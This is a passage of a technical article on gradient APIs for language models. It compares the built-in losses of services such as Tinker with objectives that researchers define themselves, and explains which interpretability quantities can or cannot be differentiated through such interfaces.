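# Gradient APIs for model research: built-in losses versus researcher-defined objectives

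## What is a gradient API, and what does it mean for the provider to fix the loss?

A gradient API is a remote interface that computes a machine-learning model's gradients and either returns them to the caller or applies them on the server. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay on the provider's machines. For each weight or intermediate value inside the model, a gradient gives the rate at which one chosen number would change if that weight or value changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models. Researchers also use them for other purposes, such as estimating which words of a prompt an answer depended on or which component inside the model produced it.

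For all of these uses, someone must choose the number whose gradient the server will compute. This number is called the objective, or the loss when the goal is to make it smaller. Most commercial services offer a few built-in losses suited to training, and the caller picks one and supplies the data. A researcher may want the gradient of something else. How much that matters depends on how a language model produces its outputs and how a backward pass works.

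### From tokens to cross-entropy

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The model first looks up a vector for each input token, called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the embedding starts the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Any vector of intermediate values inside the model is called an activation.

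After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector at each position by a large matrix and obtains a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With z_i for the logit of token i:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The log-probability of token i is log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log-probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

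Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next, summed over positions:

L = −Σ_t w_t · log p(target token at position t)

The weights w_t let the caller leave positions out of the loss. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202*, part of the documentation for the Tinker training service, the prompt "The capital of France is" has five tokens and the continuation " Paris." has two. The prompt tokens get weight 0 and the continuation tokens get weight 1. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model has a loss of 1.1715 on this example, so it assigned the two continuation tokens a joint probability of exp(−1.1715), or about 31%.

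### The backward pass

Computing the loss from the input is the forward pass. The backward pass is the chain rule of calculus, run from that one number back towards the input. Take a layer that turns a vector h into a vector h′. By the time the backward pass reaches this layer it has already worked out the upstream gradient, the slope of the objective with respect to the layer's output:

g = ∂L/∂h′

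To continue it needs the slope with respect to the layer's input, which is a vector-Jacobian product:

∂L/∂h = Jᵀg, where J = ∂h′/∂h

The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of each entry of h′ with respect to each entry of h. Software almost never builds this table because it would be enormous. Instead, each operation in the model has a routine that takes g and computes Jᵀg directly. This product is the upstream gradient for the layer below.

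This is also why the objective has to be a single number. One backward pass propagates one upstream gradient through the model and gives the gradient of one number with respect to everything it depends on. A researcher who wants separate gradients for fifty numbers needs fifty passes, or has to settle for the gradient of a weighted sum of them.

The loss determines the gradient that starts the backward pass. In the three-token example, with the first token as target, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), which is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the target. If the researcher wanted to use the first logit minus the second as the objective instead, the starting vector would be (1, −1, 0), and the server would then run the same routines through the same layers. A provider that fixes the loss therefore fixes the rule that turns the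 caller's data into this first upstream gradient, and the place where that gradient enters the model.

### What to differentiate, with respect to what, and who receives the result

Discussions of gradient access tend to run together three choices that a provider can make separately.

One is the objective. Cross-entropy suits training because it rewards the model for predicting text. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often want something narrower. A logit difference, such as the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Lyon" at the same position, measures the model's preference between two answers and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property off an activation, such as whether the statement in the prompt is false. Its score is w·h + b for an activation h at a chosen layer,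 and the gradient of that score shows which parts of the input pushed it up or down. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each tracks one recognisable concept. A feature's value can also serve as an objective.

The backward pass for the logit difference starts at the logits, as it does for cross-entropy. For the probe score, it starts in the middle of the model, with the vector w as the first upstream gradient, and does not involve the layers above that point. The same is true for the sparse-autoencoder feature, except that the vector is a column of the autoencoder's weights, provided the feature is active.

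A second choice is what to differentiate with respect to. Training needs gradients for the weights. Someone measuring the influence of each input word, or searching for a prompt that triggers a given behaviour, needs them for the input embeddings. Attribution patching needs them for activations. It estimates how an objective would change if one activation took the value it had in another run, by multiplying the difference between the two values by the gradient. A server that computes weight gradients already computes most of these other gradients along the way. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the weight gradient is the upstream gradient times xᵀ, so the server must hold the upstream gradient in memory, at least briefly, for every layer the backward pass goes through.

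In Tinker, the gradient seems to stay on the server. The forward_backward call will ["compute and accumulate the gradients", according to](#) Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, and a separate call, optim_step, uses the accumulated total to update the model. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* includes gradients in its description of what forward_backward returns, but the results in the tutorial contain only each token's log-probability and summary figures such as the loss.

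Tinker withholds the gradient, but a customer could in principle recover part of it, up to rounding. Customers can download the weights they have trained, and optim_step uses standard AdamW, whose constants the caller can set. On a first step without weight decay, AdamW moves each weight by −η·g/(|g| + ε), where g is now the gradient for that weight, η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that normally just prevents division by zero. If the caller sets ε far above any |g|, the movement becomes almost exactly proportional to g, so subtracting the old weights from the new would recover the gradient. This would work only for the weights that Tinker trains, which are small matrices added alongside the frozen originals (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), and it would not give gradients for activations.

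Any combination of the three choices is possible. A service could accept a custom objective and still return nothing to the caller. Another could allow only cross-entropy but return its gradient at every layer, which would be very useful for attribution patching but add little for fine-tuning. So a service that advertises "custom losses" may not return the gradients a researcher needs.

### The services that exist

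The most restrictive services run the whole training job, and the customer never handles the gradients. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer chooses a base model, a file of examples and a method. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists the methods as supervised training, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. For supervised training, the customer can adjust the batch size, the number of passes over the data and a multiplier on the learning rate. The reinforcement method also takes a grader, which scores the model's outputs, but OpenAI's own algorithm turns those scores into gradients. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists similar settings for Google's closed Gemini models: the number of passes, the size of the trainable adapter and a learning-rate multiplier.

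Even this much access is shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost the ability to start jobs on 7 May 2026, those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining active customers will lose it on 6 January 2027.

Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, gives the caller much more control. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* contrasted its low-level building blocks with the ready-made pipelines of services such as OpenAI's. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a training loop that runs on the caller's own computer and reaches the server through four functions: `sample` generates text, `forward_backward` computes gradients, `optim_step` updates the weights, and `save_state` stores the result. The caller selects a loss by passing its name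 to `forward_backward`. As of November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists seven losses. In the table, p is the probability of a token under the model in training, q is its probability under the model that generated the text, and the advantage is a score for how much better than expected that text turned out.

| Name in the call | Purpose | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| cross_entropy | supervised learning | raises the log-probability of the target tokens |
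| importance_sampling | reinforcement learning | multiplies the advantage by the ratio p/q |
| ppo | reinforcement learning | does the same, but clips the ratio to prevent large updates |
| cispo | reinforcement learning | uses the clipped ratio as a weight on the log-probability |
| dro | reinforcement learning | adds a quadratic penalty as p moves away from q |
| gspo | reinforcement learning | clips one ratio for the whole sequence instead of one per token |
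| stable_reinforce | reinforcement learning | stays stable when the trained and sampling models differ |

The list of built-in losses has grown. Thinking Machines' earlier *Loss functions in Tinker* had only the first three, and in late August 2026 the navigation menu beside Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* had five, without gspo and stable_reinforce. The stable_reinforce loss is still in alpha, and Thinking Machines' *What's new* warns that its interface may change.

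The choice of built-in loss can matter a great deal. Thinking Machines ran the " Paris." example through several of the losses, with an invented q of exp(−1.5), about 0.22, for each of the two tokens and an advantage of 1. The printed values imply that the model gave the tokens probabilities of roughly 0.69 and 0.45, so the ratios p/q were about 3.1 and 2.0. Both exceed PPO's default ceiling of 1.2, so the ppo loss was −2.4, the negative sum of two ratios clipped to 1.2. A small change in the weights would not change that loss, so its gradient on this example is zero. The cispo loss was 1.4058, which is 1.2 times the cross-entropy, and its gradient is 1.2 times the cross-entropy gradient. The caller can change the clipping thresholds but not the formula. All of these losses depend on the model only through the log-probabilities of tokens that the caller supplied, and none involves a probe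 or a feature.

Tinker serves open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: the Qwen, Nemotron, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, along with Thinking Machines' own Inkling. A researcher who needs a loss Tinker doesn't offer can therefore run the same model elsewhere and differentiate any loss they like, if they have the hardware. The hardware requirement can be substantial, since Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, which take up about 1.2 terabytes at two bytes each. That model was briefly available without open weights. Thinking Machines launched it on 6 November 2026 and promised the weights for the following week, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), and has since released them. Researchers can't run a closed model elsewhere, so a fixed loss is a hard limit for anyone outside the company that owns it.

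Other hosts have copied the pattern or arrived at it independently. Baseten's *Loss functions* lists eight named losses, including DPO in beta. Some models support only some of these losses, and the long-context configuration of GLM 5.3 does not even support cross-entropy. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes losses that the caller selects by name and a slower route for objectives that the caller writes in Python.

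### The range of designs

Gradient APIs can be ranked by how much control they give the caller over the objective. The most restrictive offer only built-in losses, so the caller influences training through the data, the per-token weights or advantages, and any settings the provider exposes.

The next kind of objective is a function, written by the researcher, that takes the output log-probabilities of supplied tokens and returns one number. Tinker supports this through a separate custom-loss call. The function can compare two whole answers or penalise overconfident predictions without the provider having to anticipate either use, but it cannot refer to anything inside the model, such as hidden activations.

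Objectives defined on internal activations remove that restriction. The caller can name a layer and a position and request the gradient of a probe's score or a feature's strength there. To support this, the provider has to give the model's activations stable names and let a backward pass start at an intermediate layer.

The most flexible kind of gradient API lets the caller submit arbitrary code to run with the model. That code could overwrite an activation halfway through the forward pass and differentiate the rest of the computation, take the gradient of a gradient, or set the next objective based on the last result. Researchers already work in roughly this way on models whose weights they hold, and libraries such as NNsight let them work similarly on models on remote servers.

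## How much can be computed from cross-entropy gradients alone?

A service that differentiates only cross-entropy can supply the gradients of many other objectives, because the gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of their gradients, even when some weights are negative. A caller who can choose the target tokens and their weights can therefore build objectives that the provider never listed, the simplest of which is the logit difference.

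### Subtracting one cross-entropy from another

Take a single position in a text and two candidate next tokens, a and b. If a is the target, the cross-entropy at that position is

CE(a) = −log p_a = −z_a + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The second term is the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it has the same value when b is the target, and it drops out of the difference:

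CE(b) − CE(a) = z_a − z_b

The cross-entropy on token b minus the cross-entropy on token a is exactly the logit of a minus the logit of b. In the earlier example, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a is the first token and b the second, the cross-entropy is about 1.41 on b and 0.41 on a, and the difference is 1, the same as the logit difference.

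| Objective | Gradient with respect to the three logits |
|---|---|
| CE(a) | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) |
| CE(b) | (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) |
| CE(b) − CE(a) | (1, −1, 0) |

The bottom row is the starting vector for a backward pass from the logit difference. The two gradients still agree after the backward pass has gone through the rest of the model, because the vector-Jacobian product at each layer is linear:

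Jᵀg_b − Jᵀg_a = Jᵀ(g_b − g_a)

In exact arithmetic, subtracting at the logits gives the same result as subtracting the gradients from two complete backward passes. In practice, subtracting at the logits is better. Two passes take twice as much compute, and low-precision arithmetic may round their shared component differently each time, so it may not cancel fully. The caller must also avoid updating the model between the two passes, or the gradients will come from different versions of it.

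### Any function of the log-probabilities

A logit difference has fixed coefficients, +1 and −1. Most objectives that researchers write are nonlinear, and for those the coefficients change as the model changes. The chain rule covers this case too. Let f be any differentiable function of the log-probabilities ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and so on, of whatever target tokens the caller has chosen. Then

∇f = Σ_k c_k ∇ℓ_k, where c_k = ∂f/∂ℓ_k

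Finding the coefficients c_k does not require the model's weights. The caller needs only the current log-probabilities, which a forward pass provides, and the formula for f. Once the caller has worked them out they are plain numbers, and the server can differentiate a surrogate loss in which they stay constant:

S = Σ_k c_k ℓ_k

This is a cross-entropy with weights −c_k, and its gradient equals the gradient of f at the model's current parameters. The function f can combine many tokens, positions and texts, but it still can't include a probe's score or a feature's strength.

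The server needs to know little about the objective to train a model with DPO. The DPO loss for one pair of answers is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The margin m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than a frozen reference copy does. Fireworks AI gives a version with β = 0.1 as an example of a loss that a customer can write. Its derivative with respect to the margin is −βσ(−βm). Before training the margin is 0, so every token of the preferred answer gets a weight of 0.05 and every token of the rejected answer gets −0.05. When the margin reaches 20, the weights are about 0.012 and −0.012. The caller handles the nonlinear part of DPO by recomputing one number per pair at each step.

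If both answers are single tokens that follow the same prompt, the margin is the logit difference minus a constant. The first DPO gradient is then −0.05 times the gradient of the logit difference. A provider whose built-in losses include DPO, such as Baseten, therefore already lets customers train on a logit difference, even if it has never offered a loss by that name.

The surrogate S matches f only in its gradient, and only at one point. Suppose f is the square of a single log-probability ℓ, which currently equals −3. Then f is 9, the coefficient is −6, and S is 18, but both f and S have the gradient −6∇ℓ. After an optimizer step, ℓ might be −2.5, which requires a coefficient of −5, so the caller has to run the model forward again to recompute the coefficient before the next step. The second derivative of f also includes terms from the changing coefficients, which S lacks, so methods that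 need second derivatives of f can't use S to compute them.

### Tinker's custom-loss call

Tinker's custom-loss call, `forward_backward_custom`, automates this procedure for an objective that the researcher writes in Python. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* divides the work into five steps:

1. The client, which is the software on the researcher's machine, prepares the examples and their target tokens.
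2. The server runs the model forward and returns the log-probability of each target token.
3. The client evaluates the researcher's function on those log-probabilities.
4. The client differentiates the function, which gives one coefficient per log-probability.
5. The server runs the model forward again and then backward, using the surrogate loss built from those coefficients, and obtains gradients for the weights it trains.

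The researcher's function stays on the researcher's machine. Thinking Machines sends the server only two of the fields attached to each example, the target tokens and the weights. In the last step, Tinkex, an open-source community version of the client for the Elixir programming language, copies the original input and targets into a new dataset and sets each weight to minus the coefficient. The server processes this as an ordinary cross-entropy request with unusual weights.

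Thinking Machines illustrates the call with a multiple-choice question. The prompt asks for the capital of France and offers London, Paris, Berlin and Madrid as answers A to D. At the last position, the researcher supplies the tokens for the four letters as targets. The function rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, then takes the cross-entropy for B.

Suppose the model gives the letters probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.60 over other tokens, such as the first word of a full sentence. The rescaled probabilities are 0.25, 0.50, 0.125 and 0.125, so the loss is −log 0.50, or 0.69. The weights sent back to the server are −0.25, 0.50, −0.125 and −0.125. They sum to zero, so the gradient is zero for the logit of every token outside the four. Ordinary cross-entropy on B would have a loss of 1.61, and minimising it would also push down the other tokens that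 hold 60% of the probability. The custom loss trains the model to choose among the letters but puts no direct pressure on it to answer with a letter.

The function can also compare texts. Thinking Machines mentions the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard way to learn from pairwise preferences, and gives the variance of all log-probabilities in a batch as a toy example. If a batch is too large for one call, splitting it across several calls gives the same gradient when the objective is a sum over examples, because the server accumulates gradients. The variance of a whole batch is not the sum of the variances of its parts, so the researcher would have to run the two halves of the procedure by hand, first collecting log-probabilities for all the texts and computing the coefficients together, then submitting the texts in pieces as ordinary weighted cross-entropy.

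### What the extra pass costs

According to Thinking Machines, a custom loss takes 1.5 times as many FLOPs (floating-point operations) as an ordinary call and up to 3 times as long.

The figure of 1.5 follows from Tinker's use of LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts the operations that LoRA requires. Multiplying an N-by-N weight matrix by an input vector takes N² multiply-adds. In the backward pass, computing the gradient for the layer's input takes another N². Computing the gradient for the matrix itself would take a third N², but the server skips that step because the matrix is frozen. The LoRA matrices are small enough to ignore. An ordinary forward and backward pass therefore takes 2N² multiply-adds, and one more forward pass raises the total to 3N², or 1.5 times as much.

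If all the weights were being trained, the compute would be 3N² for an ordinary pass and 4N² for the custom route, or 1.33 times as much. This ratio applies to some customers of Fireworks AI, which offers both full-parameter and low-rank training and supports the same custom-loss call.

Thinking Machines attributes the longer wait to the way it schedules requests. Tinker's machines work in lock-step on jobs from many customers. According to Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood*, when one request depends on the result of another, the first runs in one cycle, but its result reaches the caller just after the next cycle has begun, so the second request has to wait for the cycle after that. The two requests take three cycles in total, compared with one for a single request. In late 2025, Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures* said a cycle lasted about 10 seconds, so a custom loss could lengthen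 a step from about 10 seconds to about 30. Thinking Machines charges only for the compute a customer uses, so the delay affects the running time more than the bill.

A plain logit difference incurs neither overhead. Its coefficients are known in advance, so the researcher can pass them as weights in one ordinary cross-entropy call. Newer versions of the Tinker client also accept certain custom losses that Thinking Machines' server computes in a single forward and backward pass.

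### What the server has to allow

All of this depends on details of the interface that a provider might settle without thinking about research at all.

The caller must be able to choose the targets, because a logit difference uses the cross-entropy of a token that may not occur in the text, such as " Lyon" after "The capital of France is". Tinker takes the input tokens and the target tokens as separate lists, so any token can be a target at any position. Some services accept only a text and treat each token as the target for the position before it. With these services, the researcher can cut the text off at the position of interest and submit it twice, each time with a different candidate token at the end. This works because a language model's logits at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point, but every comparison then needs its own copy of the text.

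The caller also needs a way to subtract gradients, either by giving the server negative weights or by subtracting the returned gradients locally. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* describes the weights as 0 or 1 in ordinary supervised training, but the field takes any real number, and the custom-loss call needs negative weights to work.

A ban on negative cross-entropy weights would be easy to bypass with the importance_sampling loss, where the caller supplies both the advantage A and the sampling probability q. If the caller sets q equal to the model's current probability p, the ratio p/q is 1 and the gradient is −A∇log p, the same as for a cross-entropy with weight A. A negative advantage then acts as a negative weight, and advantages are routinely negative in reinforcement learning because some answers are worse than average.

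Even a service with only cross-entropy and non-negative weights could produce the right gradient if it accepted a target distribution over the whole vocabulary. The gradient of that loss with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus the target's. In the three-token example, a target distribution of (0.165, 0.745, 0.090) gives (0.5, −0.5, 0), which is half the gradient of the logit difference. However, the researcher would have to supply a weight for every token in the vocabulary, including those they don't care about.

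Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* documents Tinker's result format, which has no field for gradients. The server therefore has to subtract the cross-entropy gradients, using signed weights. A researcher can train a model on a logit difference this way, but can't use the same call to find out which words of the prompt the difference depended on.

Allowing several targets per position reduces how much text a researcher has to submit, but it doesn't expand what the method can compute. Tinker's cross-entropy accepts K targets at each of N positions, each with its own weight. Thinking Machines' worked example uses 20 targets per position, and the company states no maximum for K, though there may be one. For a separate call that scores chosen tokens without computing gradients, Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* says that the server caps the prompt length multiplied by the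 number of distinct tokens, but it doesn't give the cap. Baseten also accepts K targets per position and requires the same K throughout a batch. If a service allows only one target per position, the researcher has to submit K copies of the text, which would be four for the multiple-choice loss.

### Why a raw logit is out of reach

No combination of cross-entropies gives the gradient of a single logit. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A function of the log-probabilities therefore can't depend on that constant, and the entries of its gradient with respect to the logits must sum to zero, as they do in all three rows of the table above. The gradient of the first logit alone is (1, 0, 0), which sums to 1.

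This is the only missing direction. The caller can get the gradient of any combination of logits whose coefficients sum to zero, provided they can name all the tokens involved. A researcher who wants something close to a raw logit can subtract from it the average logit of a set of comparison tokens. If that set is the whole three-token vocabulary, the first logit minus the average has the gradient (0.67, −0.33, −0.33).

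Losing the common level of the logits matters little for most questions about a model's behaviour, because that level has no effect on the output. A token's raw logit can rise while its probability falls, if the other logits rise faster. But the common level does matter to a researcher who wants to reproduce a result stated in raw logits or study the normalising term itself. Some developers add a penalty on that term during training to keep the logits from drifting, and a caller can't build such a penalty from log-probabilities.

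The provider could lift this restriction with little extra computation. A raw logit is the log-probability plus the logarithm of the normalising sum, which the server has to compute anyway. The cross-entropy routine that AWS publishes for its Trainium chips stores this value for every position, next to the loss. If a service also returned this value and accepted a weight for it, researchers could differentiate raw logits as easily as log-probabilities.

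### Objectives that involve the whole vocabulary

Some objectives can be computed in principle but require a great deal of computation. The entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, such as a fine-tuned model's predictions from the original's. Both are differentiable functions of the log-probabilities, so the surrogate method applies, but both involve every token in the vocabulary at every position.

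For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a text with 1,000 positions, there are 150 million log-probabilities. Tinker's format for returning the most likely tokens stores each log-probability as a 32-bit number, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.TopkPromptLogprobs*. At four bytes each, they take up 600 MB. The server has to send them to the researcher, who has to send back another 600 MB of weights. Each transfer takes about five seconds at one gigabit per second, so a batch of 64 such texts would take about five minutes each way.

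Tinker's examples use 64-bit integers for token IDs, so naming every token as a target at every position would add another 1.2 GB, unless the server had a shorthand for "all tokens". Existing clients aren't designed for requests this large. Tinkex, for example, splits its requests into pieces of at most 5 MB.

Almost all of this overhead comes from moving data. A server that computed the entropy itself could process the vocabulary in blocks and keep one number per position, much as the AWS routine does for cross-entropy.

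Researchers who can't change the server usually keep only the most likely tokens at each position. Keeping 20 tokens at each of 1,000 positions takes 80 kilobytes, less than 1/7,000 of the full amount. Thinking Machines uses this truncation for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The researcher rescales the teacher's top 20 probabilities to sum to 1 and supplies them as weights. Because the teacher's probabilities are constants, the objective is already a weighted cross-entropy and needs no second forward pass. In the notes to one of its Tinker distillation recipes, Thinking Machines claims that 20 tokens match the full-vocabulary KL divergence in practice.

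That claim does not necessarily extend to other objectives or to much smaller K. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained students on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with different numbers of teacher tokens (K). As K fell, the students' median cross-entropy improved but their mean cross-entropy got worse. A language model judge scored the student trained with only five teacher tokens highest, and that student's median cross-entropy was lower than its teacher's.

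This may be because, with truncated and rescaled targets, the ideal student puts all its probability on the teacher's top few tokens. It does better at the many positions where the real next token is among them, but very badly at the few where it isn't. That may help a model write fluent stories, but truncation changes the quantity being measured, which matters to someone who wants to know how far two models differ.

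A researcher can partly address the problem by treating all the remaining tokens as a single category. Its probability is 1 minus the sum of the K known probabilities, which is a differentiable function of the K log-probabilities. The KL divergence over these K + 1 categories is a lower bound on the true value. It accounts for the tail's total probability but not for how that probability is distributed within the tail.

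Sampling avoids the cut-off altogether. The gradient of the entropy at one position is

∇H = −Σ_i p_i (log p_i) ∇log p_i

The entropy's gradient is an average over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, so a few random draws give an estimate that is right on average. Thinking Machines' sampling call can draw several alternative tokens at every position of a prompt and return their log-probabilities. To estimate the gradient from k draws, the researcher submits the drawn tokens as targets and weights each by its log-probability divided by k. The draws have to come from the model's current weights at a temperature of 1 (temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before sampling). In training, the noise averages out over many positions and steps, but someone analysing a single prompt would need many draws to get a stable answer.

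Researchers can also make mistakes with sampled objectives, because the surrogate method differentiates the function they wrote, which may not be the quantity they meant. One of the examples from Fireworks AI adds a KL penalty to a reinforcement-learning loss by summing log p − log r over the sampled tokens, where p is the probability under the current model and r is the probability under a reference model. On text freshly sampled from the current model, the average of that sum is the KL divergence. But its derivative gives every sampled token the same coefficient, and the average of ∇log p over the model's own samples is exactly zero. The penalty therefore adds noise to the gradient but, on average, does not pull the model towards the reference model.

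Changing the model also changes which tokens it samples. To account for this at a single position, the researcher can hold log p − log r constant and use it as the coefficient of log p. Thinking Machines recommends putting the penalty into the reward instead, which has the same effect and also accounts for how each token affects the text that follows.

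## Which quantities stay out of reach of any loss on the outputs?

Entropy and KL divergence are inefficient to compute through a restrictive API, but both are functions of the model's log-probabilities. A probe's score and many other quantities that interpretability researchers want to differentiate are functions of activations instead. Their gradients require a backward pass that starts inside the model, which a service that offers only losses on the outputs can't run.

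### Objectives defined on activations

Probes and sparse autoencoders usually read the residual stream. Each layer has two main blocks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes one position at a time and attention, which moves information between positions. The MLP expands its input x into a much wider vector, whose entries are called neurons. At position t, an attention head computes a query vector q_t, takes its dot product with a key vector k_s from each position s up to t, and applies a softmax to the results. The resulting weights form the attention pattern and determine how much information position t takes from each of those positions.

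| Objective | Formula | Gradient that starts the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | w·h + b | w, at the residual stream h |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | ReLU(e_i·h + b_i) | e_i at h if the feature is active, otherwise 0 |
| Neuron | SiLU(g_n·x) × (u_n·x) | 1 at neuron n, 0 at every other neuron |
| Attention weight | A_ts = exp(q_t·k_s/√d) / Σ_r exp(q_t·k_r/√d) | A_ts(1 − A_ts) at the score for position s, −A_ts·A_tr at the score for each other position r |
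| Distance between two runs | ‖h − h′‖² | 2(h − h′) at h, −2(h − h′) at h′ |

e_i is the autoencoder's input vector for feature i, d is the length of the query vectors, and g_n and u_n are rows of the MLP's weight matrices. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and SiLU is a smoother function of similar shape. The two runs in the last row might use the same question in English and French, or the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. Developers also use such distances as training losses, for example to keep a model's internal representations stable while they change its behaviour.

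Researchers who have the weights on their own machine can differentiate any of these quantities with standard tools. For example, Captum is a library for explaining model outputs, and its *Neuron Attribution* documentation describes a function that can target either one neuron or any formula that turns a layer's neurons into one number per example.

An output loss produces a gradient at the probe's layer, but that gradient measures how h affects the chosen outputs, not how the input affects the probe's score.

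A model's outputs don't determine its activations, so no formula on the log-probabilities can recover them. If the provider doubles u_n for one neuron and halves the weights through which that neuron writes to the residual stream, the neuron's activation doubles but the model's outputs stay exactly the same on every prompt. Any function of the outputs alone gives the same value for both versions of the model, so it must be wrong for at least one. Similarly, a change of coordinates in the residual stream can change a probe's score without changing the outputs.

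Tinker's custom-loss call has a setting for the type of input the researcher's function receives, but Thinking Machines lists log-probabilities as the only supported value.

### Rebuilding a probe's gradient from output gradients

If the API also returns gradients at the probe's layer, a researcher could in principle combine enough output gradients to obtain the probe's gradient, so "out of reach" is slightly too strong.

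Let H be the residual stream at the probe's layer, at all positions at once, and let X be the input embeddings. For each output objective y_j, such as the log-probability of one token at one position, the API returns two gradients:

u_j = ∂y_j/∂H and v_j = ∂y_j/∂X

If the input can affect the outputs only through H, the chain rule gives v_j = Jᵀu_j, where J = ∂H/∂X is the same for every output objective. Now let W be the gradient of the probe's score s with respect to H, which is w at the probe's position and zero everywhere else. The researcher trained the probe and so knows W. If they can find coefficients c_j for which Σ_j c_j u_j = W, then

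Σ_j c_j v_j = Jᵀ Σ_j c_j u_j = JᵀW = ∂s/∂X

The same combination of input gradients is the probe's input gradient, and the researcher never needs to know J.

Suppose a model has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, two hidden values, h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2 and h_2 = 3x_2, and two outputs, y_1 = h_1 + h_2 and y_2 = h_1 − h_2. A researcher who wants the gradient of h_1 can get it by adding half of each output's gradient. With respect to the hidden values, the output gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and half of each adds up to (1, 0), the gradient of h_1. With respect to the inputs, the output gradients are (1, 5) and (1, −1), and half of each adds up to (1, 2), which is also the gradient of h_1.

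In a real model, this works only if the residual stream at the chosen layer carries everything forward. In a standard transformer it does, as long as H includes every position, because later layers use attention to read from earlier positions. The argument fails for designs in which later layers also read directly from layers below the probe.

This condition also makes the method much less useful for neurons. Because information can bypass the MLP through the residual stream, the researcher would have to do the matching in the residual stream before the MLP. The neuron's gradient there depends on g_n and u_n, which the provider keeps private. Attention weights have the same problem, because their gradients depend on the private matrices that produce the queries and keys. The method is best suited to probes, to features from an autoencoder that the researcher holds, and to distances between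 hidden states that the API returns.

The output gradients must also span the space, and they never quite do. Before computing the logits, the model normalises the final residual vector by dividing it by its own size. Scaling that vector up or down therefore has almost no effect on the logits, and the output gradients have almost no component along it. For a probe on this final vector, the researcher can recover all of w except the part that points along h:

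missing part = (w·h / ‖h‖²) h

The factor w·h is the probe's score without the constant b, so for vectors of similar length, the gap is largest where the probe responds most strongly. At earlier layers, the output gradients also miss at least one direction per position.

Even where a solution exists, it may be too sensitive to rounding. If the second output in the small example were h_1 + 1.001h_2, the researcher would need 1,001 times the first gradient minus 1,000 times the second. Language models often run in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A 0.2% rounding error in one of those gradients would become an error of about 2 in a result that should be 1. The problem would be worst for probes that detect something the model represents but hardly uses in its outputs, which are often the probes researchers care about most.

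This approach also requires a lot of computation and storage. If a model's residual stream has 8,192 entries per position, H has 819,200 entries for a 100-token prompt. A probe at the last position could therefore need up to 819,200 backward passes, compared with one if the server accepted w as the starting gradient. At a tenth of a second per pass, that would take almost 23 hours. Storing the gradients at H would take about 2.7 terabytes at four bytes per number, and storing the input gradients would take another 2.7 terabytes. A probe on the tenth token would need only 81,920 passes, because outputs at later positions aren't required. The researcher could reuse the gradients for any other probe at the same layer on the same prompt, but would have to recompute them for a new prompt or after a weight update.

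If the API returns activations and accepts arbitrary input embeddings, a simpler method takes a similar amount of compute. The researcher could slightly change each of the 819,200 input numbers in turn, run the model forward each time and measure how much the probe's score moves. This needs no gradients and doesn't depend on what the outputs span. Neither method is practical for more than a few short prompts.

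Tinker allows neither, since it returns no gradients for activations. Even if a researcher knew the right coefficients, applying them on the server would also change weights above the probe's layer, where a real probe objective has zero gradient.

### Circuits of features

Researchers use internal objectives to study how one part of a model affects another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, then searched for the features the model used to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars".

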